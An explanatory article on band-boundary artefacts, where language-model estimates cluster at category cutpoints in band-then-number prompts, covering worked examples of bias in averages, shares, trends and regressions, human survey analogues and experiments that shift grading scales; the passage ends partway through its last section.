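# Band-boundary artefacts in the numbers language models give: why estimates cluster at category cutpoints and what this does to measurement

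## What a band-boundary artefact is

A band-boundary artefact is a distortion in numerical data in which too many numbers fall on or beside the boundaries between categories because of where the researcher set those boundaries, not because of the items themselves. It can arise when a researcher sorts items into categories with numeric ranges and then asks for an exact number within the chosen range. The problem concerns anyone who uses a large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, to measure things, for example to grade essays or estimate how long a task would take.

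Suppose a researcher has descriptions of 100 office tasks. In one prompt, the researcher asks a model to choose how long each task would take a person (under 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, or 4 to 8 hours) and then to estimate the number of hours. This invented table shows the kind of result that causes problems.

| Hours given | Band chosen first | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 1 hour | 6 |
| 0.5 | under 1 hour | 14 |
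| 0.75 | under 1 hour | 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 4 hours | 27 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 4 hours | 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 hours | 9 |
| 2.5 | 1 to 4 hours | 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 4 hours | 13 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 hours | 8 |
| 5 | 4 to 8 hours | 2 |
| 6 | 4 to 8 hours | 5 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 hours | 1 |

Of the 100 answers, 48 are exactly 1 or exactly 4. In the middle band, 40 of the 60 answers are at one of its two ends. Someone who plotted these numbers might conclude that office work comes in one-hour and four-hour pieces. The artefact is hard to spot because that could be true. If it is false, averages, shares and trends computed from the hours can be wrong, by an amount that depends on how the true durations are spread within each band.

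Each of the three choices is a *band*, a category that covers a stated range of numbers. The values 1 and 4, where one band ends and the next begins, are *cutpoints*. A *two-step question* is a prompt that asks for a band first and then for a number inside it. A *range constraint* is the rule that the number must lie between the band's minimum and maximum.

*Heaping* is a wider term for the concentration of answers on a few values of a scale, whatever the cause. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found it in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* when they had models score political texts from 1 to 9. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave most of a set of American campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. The 1 is an end of the scale, but the 8 is neither an end nor the middle, and few people would call it round. So heaping can occur with no boundary nearby. A band-boundary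 artefact is a narrower kind of heaping, in which the excess falls at or near the cutpoints and would move if the researcher drew the bands elsewhere.

The answer 4 also appears under two bands in the table, because "1 to 4" and "4 to 8" both contain it. Questionnaires for people have the same flaw. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked its staff what percentage of their work involved AI tools and offered 0–20%, 20–40% and so on, so a person at exactly 20% had two correct answers. When many answers sit on a cutpoint, the share of items in each band depends on which of the two bands each of those answers was put in.

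### Why researchers ask twice

The first step looks redundant if the researcher wants the hours, and some projects skip it. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how many hours a competent professional would need for the same tasks. The prompt offered no bands. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked GPT-5 a similar question about 5,305 coding sessions.

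Both projects needed numbers they could calculate with. Anthropic multiplied hours by wages to price the work, and compared the hours with the time people spent using Claude. From this it estimated that current models could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity over a decade. METR divided the estimated time without AI by the time its staff had actually worked, and got time savings of about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. To do these calculations with a band such as "1 to 4 hours", someone must first choose a single number to represent it.

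An open number is hard to check, though, because nobody can write down what makes a task a 2.5 and not a 3. A category can have a written description, which lets a second reader check whether the item fits. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of language models, the developers described every score that a grading model could award, because they wanted to know what each score meant. They kept the descriptions despite some evidence that vaguer instructions agree better with human graders. For some criteria, they found five levels too fine even for experts and went down to two. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) note in *The signal is the ceiling* that work with categories usually comes with a fixed list of labels, a codebook and human answers to compare against. They regard a number on a continuous scale as a different kind of measurement problem.

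A two-step question is meant to produce both a category that can be checked and a number for the spreadsheet. Human examiners used this method before language models did. Under the Thai Bar Council's grading regulation, an examiner places an essay in one of eight tiers and then picks a score, in half points, from that tier's range. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models grade 15 essay answers the same way and return both the tier and the score.

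Their case shows that choosing a tier can affect the score much more than choosing a number within it. For answers that reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive statute, one human examiner gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave 6 to 8. The regulation does not specify which tier such answers belong in. The tier for a correct conclusion with good reasoning runs only from 7 to 8, so an examiner who chooses it can then change the score by only one point.

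That tier also shows that answers can cluster at the edges of a narrow band by chance. In half points it permits only 7, 7.5 and 8, so a grader who picked among them at random would land on an edge two times in three. The band of 1 to 4 hours, in half-hour steps, has seven permitted values, and random choice would put about 29% of answers on an edge. The invented table has 67%, which needs another explanation. The Thai ranges also overlap in places. A score of 5 can come from either of two tiers, so anyone who stores only the number cannot recover the tier.

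### How a language model produces a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word, or one or two digits. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks either the most likely token or one at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Numbers are produced the same way, so "2.5" may take three steps while "4" takes one.

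The probabilities come from training rather than measurement, and training text contains some numbers far more often than others. Licht and colleagues report that "25 percent" occurs about five million times in Dolma, a public collection of training text, against about one million for 24 or 26 percent. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites older psychological work for the general pattern that round numbers serve as landmarks and appear disproportionately often in language.

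In a two-step question, the model chooses a band before it gives the number of hours, so the text before the number also includes the band. If the model chose "1 to 4 hours", that phrase appears in both the list of choices and the model's first answer. The text therefore already contains the digits 1 and 4, but not 2.5. Prompts can add other material before the number. Anthropic asked for two to five sentences of reasoning first, and those sentences also influence the number.

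The model may also have little information on which to base its number. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones and found them within a factor of two to three on average. If the error is a factor of three in either direction, a task that a person puts at 2 hours could get any estimate from 40 minutes to 6 hours, a range that overlaps all three bands in the example. If a model can barely tell which band is right, its choice between 2 and 3 hours will contain very little information about the task, and habit can strongly influence which one it gives.

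### Four causes of the same picture

A spike at a cutpoint has at least four possible sources:

1. Attraction to the stated edges. The prompt contains the numbers 1 and 4, and the model repeats one of them. This is the band-boundary artefact proper.
2. Round-number preference, a tendency to answer with multiples of 5, 10 or other familiar numbers. Researchers like round cutpoints, so a model that would have answered "4 hours" to an open question still adds to the pile at the cutpoint.
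3. A default to the band's midpoint. When the description gives no help, the middle is the safe guess, here 2.5 or 6. Such spikes do depend on where the bands are, though they normally fall away from the cutpoints. In a narrow band, rounding can put them there: the middle of 1 to 2 hours is 1.5, which in whole hours becomes 1 or 2.
4. Real items that lie near the cutpoint. Some tasks take an hour because the calendar slot does. In the survey data of Hong and colleagues, about half of roughly 10,000 baseball fans rated their day at the ballpark 9 or 10 out of 10. That pile is genuine, and a model that failed to reproduce it would be wrong.

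The researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving the same model the same 100 tasks with cutpoints at 1.3 and 3.3 hours. If the stated edges attract answers, the spikes would move to 1.3 and 3.3. A midpoint default would produce a spike at 2.3, the middle of the new middle band. Round-number preference would leave the answers on whole and half hours.

Imagining that the cutpoints move can't show whether a cluster reflects the tasks' true lengths or a preference for whole numbers. If the tasks truly take 1 and 4 hours, a good estimator answers 1 and 4 wherever the cutpoints are, and so does a poor one that prefers whole numbers. Only tasks of known length can distinguish the two. If the model answers 4 hours for tasks measured at 3.2 and 5.1 hours, the cluster at 4 doesn't reflect their true lengths.

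A second comparison is to ask for the number without offering any bands. A spike that still appears cannot come from the bands, and the same is true of other distortions. When Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with tracked times for 1,000 software tasks, Claude overestimated the short tasks and underestimated the long ones. That prompt had no bands, so similar compression towards the middle in two-step data is weak evidence of a band effect.

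Real results may not fit any one cause neatly. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade answers on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and 58.5% of its scores were 7.0, the round number just inside the top edge. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, which is neither round nor an edge. Round-number preference also depends on the question. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that when models are free to pick any number from a range, those trained to follow instructions avoid multiples of 5 and 10, while the same kind of model before that training does not. A researcher therefore can't measure the preference on one task and subtract it from the results of every other task.

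### What single scores can and cannot show

Very few studies test two-step questions directly. Most of the published evidence concerns *pointwise scoring*, in which a model scores each item separately on a bounded scale. The usual setting is automated grading, in which one model, called an "LLM judge", marks another's answers in mathematics, programming or conversation. Developers use LLM judges because human marking is slow and expensive, as Kim and colleagues note. A judge can also compare two answers and name the better one without giving either a number.

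*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a typical study in this literature, drew ten ratings for each response and found that scores bunched near the top of the scale and often tied. One in five ratings, and often more, differed from the judge's most common score for that response. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale on texts that people had already rated for sentiment and toxicity.

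Work of this kind can show which numbers models favour and whether the printed range alone changes the answer. Kim and colleagues changed only the range, keeping the graded answer, criteria and judge fixed, and scores moved even after conversion to a common scale. This makes a band-boundary artefact plausible but does not establish one, because the ends of a grading scale mean best and worst, and a cutpoint such as four hours has no such meaning. The same judge gave full marks in 78.9% of cases on a 0-to-5 scale, but full marks may have been correct in many of those cases.

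An inner cutpoint such as 4 hours also has a band on each side. Answers can move up to it from the band below and down to it from the band above, and in an average the two movements may partly cancel. At the top of a scale, answers can move to the endpoint only from below, so this cancellation cannot happen. Choosing a band first may also affect the number. When a model writes "1 to 4 hours", it repeats the edges, which might make it more likely to answer with one of them, but it also narrows the choice, which limits how far the number can stray. Single-score experiments cannot show which effect is larger. Kim and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to grading with written descriptions for each level, the pointwise design closest to bands, and they describe the mechanism as unclear.

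The Thai bar grading has the right structure to test for a band-boundary artefact, but Akarajaradwong and colleagues used it to study agreement between graders. A direct test would give the same model the same items with two sets of band boundaries, and would include enough items of known size to show which answers were wrong.

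## How clustering at cutpoints biases averages, shares and trends

We can calculate how much clustering at the cutpoints would distort results before any experiment tests whether the bands cause it. The calculations in this section apply directly to two-step questions. The real data come from related settings, mostly people who round their own answers and human annotators who choose a band without giving a number.

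### The average and the spread inside one band

Suppose a band runs from a to b, with width w = b − a, and the true values are uniformly distributed across it, so the true average is the midpoint. Suppose also that the model gives the lower cutpoint a for a share pL of the items and the upper cutpoint b for a share pU, whatever their true values, and gives the true value for the rest.

An item that moves to the lower edge loses w/2 on average, because the average item started in the middle. An item that moves to the upper edge gains w/2. The bias, meaning the reported average minus the true one, is therefore

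(pU − pL) × w/2

In the band of 1 to 4 hours, w is 3 hours. Suppose 60% of the answers go to 1 hour and 10% to 4 hours. The bias is (0.1 − 0.6) × 1.5, or −0.75 hours. The reported average is therefore 1.75 hours, 30% below the true average of 2.5 hours.

Only the difference between the two shares affects the average. If 35% of answers went to each edge, the average would be exactly right even though 70% of the individual answers were wrong.

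The spread would be wrong, however. Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For values spread evenly across a band of width w, the variance is w²/12, which is 0.75 for 1 to 4 hours. An answer at either edge is w/2 from the middle, so if half of all answers sit at each edge, the variance is w²/4, or 2.25, three times the true figure. A model that always answers with the midpoint reduces the variance within the band to zero. The average is 2.5 hours in both cases, so a researcher who checked only the average would notice neither problem.

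### Bands that widen, and bands with no top

Durations can run from minutes to weeks, so researchers often make each band wider than the one before. Suppose each band runs from a to r times a. Its true average is a(1 + r)/2. If every answer is at the lower edge, the reported average is a, which is too low by

1 − 2/(1 + r)

That is 33% when each band doubles and 60% when each band quadruples, as "1 to 4 hours" does.

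Bands of equal width w distort comparisons less than unequal bands do. If every answer drops to the lower edge of its band, each band's average falls by w/2, and the loss cancels when a researcher compares two large and varied groups. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (2021) treats rounding down, up and to the nearest value as one operation with different constant offsets. The offset changes the average but not the variance.

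With widening bands the loss in hours grows from band to band, as in this invented set of 100 tasks.

| Band (hours) | Tasks | True total hours | Total if every answer is the lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| 4 to 16 | 30 | 300 | 120 |
| 16 to 64 | 10 | 400 | 160 |
| All | 100 | 850 | 340 |

The ten longest tasks account for 47% of the hours. If the model gave the band edge as its estimate for those ten alone, the total would fall by 240 hours, or 28%. If it did so only for the 60 shortest tasks, the total would fall by 90 hours, or 11%. Multiplying hours by wages, as Anthropic did with its open-question estimates, produces a total of this kind. The cluster that biases the total most may therefore contain only a few answers and barely show in a chart.

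A top band such as "more than 4 hours" is worse still, because it has no upper edge and so no midpoint. von Hippel, Scarpino and Holas (2014), in *Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes*, dealt with this problem in American household incomes, where the top category was "$200,000 or more". The usual remedy is to assume that the top values follow a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve whose shape depends on a number α. If α is above 1, the average of the top band is its lower bound multiplied by α/(α − 1). Otherwise, the average is infinite.

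With a lower bound of 4 hours, the average is 8 hours if α is 2, 12 hours if α is 1.5 and 44 hours if α is 1.1. A model that answers "4" underestimates the average by a fraction 1/α, or 50%, 67% and 91% in these three cases. The researcher has to estimate α from the number of items in the top two bands, and von Hippel and colleagues found that in small samples this method can produce arbitrarily large or infinite averages.

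Setting a maximum for an open-ended band avoids an infinite value but adds an assumption. METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to estimate durations for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Contractors had sorted the problems into four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. METR took 16 hours as the top of the last band. Only three problems were in that band, so the choice made little difference. *BRIDGE* (2026) later used the performance of AI models to predict how long humans would take on the same collection, and its predictions reached 64 hours. Nobody timed the work, but the predictions suggest that some problems could take longer than 16 hours. In a collection with more long problems, the chosen maximum could determine much of the total.

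### Shares above a threshold

Many reports give the share of tasks above a threshold instead of an average. Suppose a model estimates exactly 4 hours for 18 of 100 tasks. The share estimated to take "at least 4 hours" is then 18 percentage points higher than the share estimated to take "more than 4 hours". With finely measured durations, the two shares would be almost equal, since hardly any task takes 4 hours to the second.

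Suppose 12 of those 18 items truly take less than 4 hours, 6 take more, and the true share above 4 hours is 30%. The "at least 4 hours" share wrongly includes the 12 items whose estimates moved up to 4 hours, which makes it 42%. The "more than 4 hours" share leaves out the 6 whose estimates moved down, which makes it 24%. The true share is between the two as long as the model chose the right band for every item. In that case, a researcher who recorded the bands as well as the numbers can recover the 30% by counting bands. In the invented table that opened the previous section, the share is 29% for "at least 4 hours", 8% for "more than 4 hours" and 16% for the top band.

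The same thing happens in health statistics, where people round without any bands to prompt them. Bertarelli and Gardini (2026), in *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators*, studied an Italian survey that asked smokers how many cigarettes they smoked a day. Answers clustered at 10 and 20, and officially, a heavy smoker is someone who smokes 20 or more. A direct count classed 23% of daily smokers as heavy smokers, but the figure was 12% after the researchers modelled the rounding. The average hardly changed, from 11.80 cigarettes to 11.83.

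Rounding to 20 can only add to the count of heavy smokers, because someone who smokes 17 a day and says 20 is counted as a heavy smoker, while someone who smokes 23 and says 20 was one already. In the average, the two errors partly cancel. Rounding also distorts medians and quartiles, because they tend to fall on a popular value. The median was exactly 10 before the adjustment and 10.96 after it.

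The adjusted figures depend on a model of how much people really smoke. But Bertarelli and Gardini also ran simulations in which they knew the true values. The direct count of heavy smokers was 35% too high when rounding was unrelated to true consumption and 74% too high when heavier smokers rounded more coarsely. The average stayed close to the true value in both cases.

When many values sit exactly at a threshold, the share below it also depends on whether the definition includes the threshold itself, a convention readers rarely notice. The Finnish paediatrician Arvo Ylppö proposed 2,500 grams as the cutoff for prematurity in 1919 without giving a reason. In 1948 the World Health Assembly defined prematurity as a birth weight of 2,500 grams or less, according to *2500-g Low Birth Weight Cutoff* (Hughes, Black and Katz, 2016). Low birth weight now means under 2,500 grams, so a baby recorded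 at exactly 2,500 would have met the 1948 definition but not the current one.

In *Birthweight*, Kong, Day and colleagues (2021) observed 23,471 births in five hospitals in Bangladesh, Nepal and Tanzania. They found substantial heaping, including at 2,500 grams, and concluded that the rate of low birth weight was probably inaccurate. To gauge the effect, they counted a quarter of the babies recorded at exactly 2,500 grams as low-weight. *Effect of birthweight measurement quality improvement on low birthweight prevalence*, a study in rural Ethiopia, counted half. If 8% of babies were recorded at exactly 2,500 grams, the two rules would give rates two percentage points apart.

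### Trends

Suppose a task used to take 3.5 hours and now takes 4.5. If the model always answers with the lower edge of the band, the reported time goes from 1 hour to 4, so a 29% rise appears as a fourfold increase. Another task could go from 1.2 hours to 3.8 and still be reported as 1 hour.

Averaging over many tasks smooths these jumps only if the tasks differ enough. Suppose the durations in a group of tasks are spread evenly between 3 and 4 hours, then between 3.5 and 4.5, then between 4 and 5. The true averages are 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours, but the reported averages are 1, 2.5 and 4. While the group crosses the cutpoint, the reported trend is three times as steep as the true one, because each estimate jumps 3 hours and the group's durations span only 1 hour. Before and after the crossing, the reported trend is flat.

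When a collection of tasks covers many bands, some tasks are always near a cutpoint, and their estimates jump at different times. The trend in hours is then roughly right if the bands have equal widths, and the percentage growth is roughly right if the bands widen by a constant ratio.

A trend can also appear when no task has changed. In the earlier example, 60% of answers were at the lower edge and 10% at the upper, and the reported average was 1.75 hours. Suppose a new version of the model puts only 30% of its answers at the lower edge. The reported average for the same tasks rises 26%, to 2.2 hours. Anyone who maintains an index of model ratings over time has to rule this out each time the model changes.

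### When the model chooses the wrong band

The discussion so far assumed that the model chose the right band. If a task takes 7 hours and the model chooses "1 to 4 hours", the highest estimate it can give within that band is 4, which is 3 hours too low. When the band is wrong, the error is at least the distance from the true value to the nearest edge of the band. An open question sets no such minimum, so a model that first assumed the task was short could still answer 7.

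Some answers at an edge may therefore also be the best the rules permit. For the 7-hour task, 4 is a better answer than 2.5. A researcher who moved all the edge answers towards the middle of the band would make that answer worse.

Models could often put tasks in the wrong band. Suppose tasks in the 1-to-4-hour band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many take 1 to 2 hours as take 2 to 4. A model whose estimates are always off by a factor of two, and are equally likely to be too high or too low, would put half of these tasks in the wrong band. If its estimates were off by a factor of three, it would misplace 79%. GPT-5's estimates for METR differed from human ones by about a factor of three.

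METR's work on SWE-bench Verified provides a real example, although human contractors, rather than a language model, chose the band for each task. METR converted each band to a single number by taking the geometric mean of its ends (the square root of their product). This gave 2 hours for the 1-to-4-hour band and 3.9 minutes for tasks under 15 minutes. METR then had people do four of the tasks from the shortest band. They took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of the four exceeded the band's upper limit. The geometric mean of those times was 32.9 minutes, more than twice that limit.

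Four tasks is a small sample, and part of the gap may arise because the contractors had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, while METR's testers had no such preparation.

METR still expected the error to distort its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Weaker models succeed mostly on easy tasks. If those tasks look shorter than they are, weaker models get horizons that are too low, and progress from weak to strong models looks too fast. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.83 minutes and the stronger o1 had one of 51.21 minutes, a 62-fold difference. On METR's own tasks, the figures were 6.42 and 39.21 minutes, a sixfold difference. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the band error may not fully explain why the ratio is larger on SWE-bench Verified.

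### Correlations and regression slopes

Researchers often put numbers like these into a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes when another rises by one unit. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) reports that most of them use a model's numbers as if they were the true values, and its simulations show that the resulting bias can be significant.

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) sets out the standard result that random error in a predictor pulls its slope towards zero and usually distorts the slopes of the other variables in the same regression.

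Edge clustering within one band weakens relationships, often severely. In the earlier example of the 1-to-4 band, 60% of answers sit at the lower edge and 10% at the upper, so only 30% vary with the true duration. If a researcher regresses the reported hours on some feature of the task, the slope is therefore 30% of its true size. If the researcher instead uses the reported hours to predict something else, such as price, the slope is only 18% of its true size, because clustering also raises the variance of the predictor from 0.75 to 1.24. The correlation between reported and true hours is 0.23.

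Across several widening bands, the bias can go the other way. Suppose every answer is the lower edge of its band, and each edge is four times the one before. A step from 1 to 4 in reported hours then represents a step from 2.5 to 10 in true average hours. If work costs $100 an hour, a regression of price on reported hours gives $250 an hour. In general, if each edge is r times the one before, the estimated slope is (1 + r)/2 times the true slope. Taking logarithms of both quantities removes this bias, because an error of the same percentage in every band becomes a constant, which doesn't affect the slope.

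The size of the error may also vary with the predictor under study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a general formula for the resulting bias. If a model's estimate of an outcome has error ε, the slope on a predictor Z is off by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z). This bias can be large even when the errors average zero.

In a hypothetical example, half the tasks have short descriptions, half have long ones, and both groups truly average 2.5 hours. For tasks with short descriptions, the model answers 1 hour for 60% of them and 4 hours for 10%. For tasks with long descriptions, these percentages are swapped. The remaining answers average 2.5 hours in both groups. The reported averages are therefore 1.75 hours for short descriptions and 3.25 hours for long ones. The overall average is still 2.5 hours, so checking it would not reveal the error, and the researcher would conclude that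 tasks with long descriptions take 1.5 hours more.

### What changes if the assumptions are false

The worked figures were based on the assumptions that true values are spread evenly across each band and that the model's tendency to answer with a band edge is unrelated to the true value. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

Values are rarely spread evenly across a wide band. In the *BRIDGE* predictions for SWE-bench Verified, task times were roughly log-normal and centred on about 4 to 15 minutes, with many short tasks and a long tail of lengthy ones. In the bands above that peak, more tasks will lie near the lower edge than near the upper.

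The same problem occurs in income data. *Better estimates from binned income data* (2017) describes a method that assigns everyone in the lower bands the midpoint of their band, then works out the top band's average from the known overall average. In 4% of American counties, the calculated average was slightly below the top band's lower limit, which is impossible. Sampling error aside, the midpoints in those counties must have been too high.

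The bias formula is easy to repair. If μ is the true average inside the band, wherever it lies, the bias is

pL(a − μ) + pU(b − μ)

If as many tasks take 1 to 2 hours as take 2 to 4, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, μ is 2.16 hours instead of 2.5. The 60-and-10 example is then 24% too low instead of 30%, and a model that always answers "1" is 54% too low instead of 60%. But equal clustering at both edges now biases the average too. If half of all answers are 1 and half are 4, the reported average is 2.5 hours, which is 16% too high.

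The assumption that clustering is independent of the true value, which *Exposure Effects on Count Outcomes with Observational Data* (2022) calls "heaping completely at random", is more doubtful. A language model that can judge durations at all will presumably answer "1" more often for a task of 1.2 hours than for one of 3.8. If so, the errors are smaller than the formula predicts. Suppose true values are uniform between 1 and 4 hours, and the model answers "1" for every task under 2 hours, a third of the total, and is right about the rest. The average is then too low by 0.17 hours. If the same number of "1" answers had gone to random tasks, it would have been too low by 0.5 hours.

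A chart of the answers cannot show which of these happened. Suppose two models both answer "1" for half the tasks in the band and "4" for the other half, so their charts are identical. If one model always picks the nearer edge and the other picks at random, the first model's answers have a correlation of 0.87 with the true times and the second's have a correlation of zero.

Dependence does not always reduce the damage, either. In the smoking simulations it roughly doubled the error in the share of heavy smokers.

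Several results need neither assumption. A model that always gives the lower edge of the correct band can't make the average too high, and if every band is correct, the average can't be off by more than the width of the widest band. The difference between the share of estimates that are "at least 4" and the share that are "more than 4" equals the height of the spike at 4, whatever caused it, and if every band is correct, the true share lies between the two. The minimum error from a wrong band also follows from arithmetic alone. The exact percentages do depend on the assumptions, so they are better used to judge the size of the bias than to correct for it.

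### Why Sheppard's corrections do not help

Sheppard's corrections, which date from 1898, adjust statistics calculated from grouped data, where a researcher has replaced every value in a band with the band's midpoint. *Symmetric and Asymmetric Rounding* (Schneeweiss, Komlos and Ahmad, 2006) explains that the average then needs no correction, but the variance is too large by about h²/12, where h is the width of the bands. Subtracting that amount gives a good estimate of the true variance.

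The formula can work surprisingly well. Schneeweiss and colleagues simulated the heights of 272 men with a variance of 7.29 square inches and sorted them into three groups with midpoints 6 inches apart. The variance of the midpoints was 10.3. Subtracting 36/12 = 3 gave 7.3.

Answering with the midpoint makes the variance too large, even though it removes all variance inside a band. In a bell-shaped distribution, more of the values in each outer band lie on the side nearer the centre, so the midpoints are too far out. This adds about h²/6 to the variance, while the loss of variation inside the bands removes h²/12. Sheppard's formula subtracts the difference, h²/12.

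If values are uniform inside every band, the midpoints do not overstate the spread, and the only error is the lost variation within bands. Sheppard's correction, which subtracts h²/12 (where h is the band width), then has the wrong sign, and the researcher should add h²/12 instead. Vardeman (2003), in *Sheppard's Correction for Variances and the "Quantization Noise Model"*, also used simple cases to show what he called "substantial limitations" of the formula. The correction needs bands of equal width and a distribution that tapers smoothly at both ends. For a normal distribution it works up to a band width of about two standard deviations, but for skewed distributions such as task times the bands must be considerably narrower.

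Edge clustering violates the basic premise that answers are at the midpoints, because some are at one edge, some are at the other, and some are accurate. Schneeweiss and colleagues explicitly exclude heaping from their analysis for a similar reason, since it affects only part of the data and the favoured values are not evenly spaced.

If equal bands of width w cover a smooth distribution and the model picks the lower or upper edge of the correct band at random, the variance is too large by w²/3. Grouping adds w²/12 and the random choice of edge adds w²/4. Sheppard's correction would remove only the first part, a quarter of the excess. If the model favoured one edge, the average would also be wrong, and Sheppard's correction does not adjust the average.

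Sheppard's correction still works for one kind of edge clustering. If every answer is the lower edge of its band, all the bands are equally wide and the distribution is smooth, the answers are ordinary grouped data shifted down by half a band. A researcher can add half the band width (w/2) to every answer and then apply the correction as usual.

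## Experiments that change the scale and keep the item the same

Experiments that change only the scale give the clearest evidence that a scale affects answers. If a model grades the same essay twice and only the range of permitted scores differs, the essay cannot explain a change in the grade.

Scores from different ranges need a common unit before anyone can compare them. The usual method converts each score to its position between the minimum and the maximum:

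converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

On a common scale from 0 to 100, a score of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 becomes 80, and so does a score of 7.0 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. If the scale had no effect, an answer would get the same converted score on both, apart from rounding and chance. A difference in converted scores between two scales is evidence of a scale effect only if it is larger than the difference between two attempts at scoring the same answer on one scale.

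This conversion suits grades, because a grade has no meaning apart from its position between worst and best. It doesn't suit hours, because a 2-hour task takes 2 hours whether the band runs from 1 to 4 hours or from 0.5 to 3. A researcher who moves the cutpoints for a time estimate should therefore compare the unconverted numbers. Repeating the same number after the scale moves can be an error in a grade but correct in an estimate of time. For example, if a model grades an item 7.0 on a scale from 6 to 7 and 7.0 again on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the converted grade drops from 100 to 80.

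### Answer categories that change what people report

Survey researchers ran such experiments on people decades before they could run them on language models. In *Response scales* (1985), the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and three colleagues asked 132 German adults to report their daily television viewing. One group chose from categories that rose in half-hour steps from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours". The other group's categories started at "up to 2½ hours" and ended at "more than 4½ hours". Both lists have a cutpoint at 2½ hours, so the share of people above it should have been about the same in both groups.

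*Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) reports that 16.2% of people given the low list (11 of 68) said they watched more than 2.5 hours of television a day, compared with 37.5% of those given the high list (24 of 64). With groups this small, the gap of 21 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

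Schwarz's explanation is that few people remember how long they watched on each occasion, so they assume that the middle of the list describes a typical person and place themselves relative to it. A later experiment, in which American students estimated weekly viewing, supports this. For a "typical undergraduate", 13% chose more than 10 hours on a low list and 71% did so on a high list, a gap of 58 points. The gap was 37 points for a close friend and 32 points for themselves. It was therefore largest for the person the students knew least about. If they had been avoiding an embarrassing answer, the gap should have been largest when they described themselves.

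The participants picked a category but gave no number, so these experiments cover only the first step of a question that asks for a band and then a number. They suggest that the set of bands offered can change which band a respondent picks. If models react in the same way, some of the error arises before the model gives a number, and a researcher who looked only for spikes at the cutpoints would miss it.

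### The first threshold in household surveys

Many people cannot or will not say exactly how much they own or spend. Interviewers in some American household surveys then ask whether the amount is above a threshold, such as $25,000, and next ask about a higher or lower threshold depending on the answer. This procedure, called *unfolding brackets*, places the amount in a band.

Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, tested whether the first threshold affects the result. They randomly assigned 4,855 older Americans to seven versions of questions about monthly spending and savings. This made the groups comparable, so if the first threshold had no effect, every version should have put about the same share of people in each band.

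*Anchoring Effects in the HRS* (Hurd, 1997) reports that raising the first threshold from $500 to $5,000 increased the estimated median for monthly spending by 73%, from about $860 to $1,490. A separate survey that collected detailed spending data found a median of $1,224 for households aged 70 or over. The two surveys differ in other ways, but this figure suggests that the low threshold made the estimates too low and the high threshold made them too high.

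Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*: people start from a number they have just heard and adjust too little. Hurd and colleagues also describe a way for random error to produce it. In their model, a person whose true spending is q hears a threshold b and answers yes if

q > b + η

where η is a random error with an average of zero. Few people spend more than $5,000 a month, so at that threshold there are many correct "no" answers for errors to change and few correct "yes" answers.

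For example, suppose that 2% of people spend more than $5,000 and that 5% of answers are wrong on either side of the threshold. Then 6.8% of people say yes, 1.9% correctly and 4.9% by mistake. At a threshold of $500, most errors go the other way. The estimates follow the threshold even though nobody is drawn towards it. A language model that judges amounts poorly could show the same pattern for the same reason.

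Hurd also analysed an experiment on house values with 7,387 people, in which the first threshold was $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. One person in each household had already stated the home's value earlier in the interview, and the first threshold had no consistent effect on those people. Among their spouses, however, raising the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 raised the median by about 9%. As with television viewing, the effect was larger for people who had less information.

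Answers still cluster without brackets, though. When Hurd and colleagues let people state their monthly spending freely, many answered $500, $1,000, $1,500 or $2,000. A fair test of brackets therefore has to compare them with an open question. Van Soest and Hurd (2008), in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*, analysed an experiment that randomly gave people either an open question about family spending or brackets from the start, and also varied the first threshold. This let them develop a test that separates errors caused by the first bracket question from errors that also affect open answers.

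### Moving the ends of a grading scale

Researchers can vary the scale more freely with language models than with people, because a model doesn't remember grading the same answer before unless the prompt includes it. Kim and colleagues used 2,284 answers that GPT-5-mini had written to questions from six test collections, covering mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME), science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), difficult open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) and instructions with explicit conditions (IFEval). GPT-5-mini then graded every answer on thirteen scales, some ordinary, such as 0 to 10, and others odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The prompt asked for a single number between the minimum and the maximum and did not describe what any number meant.

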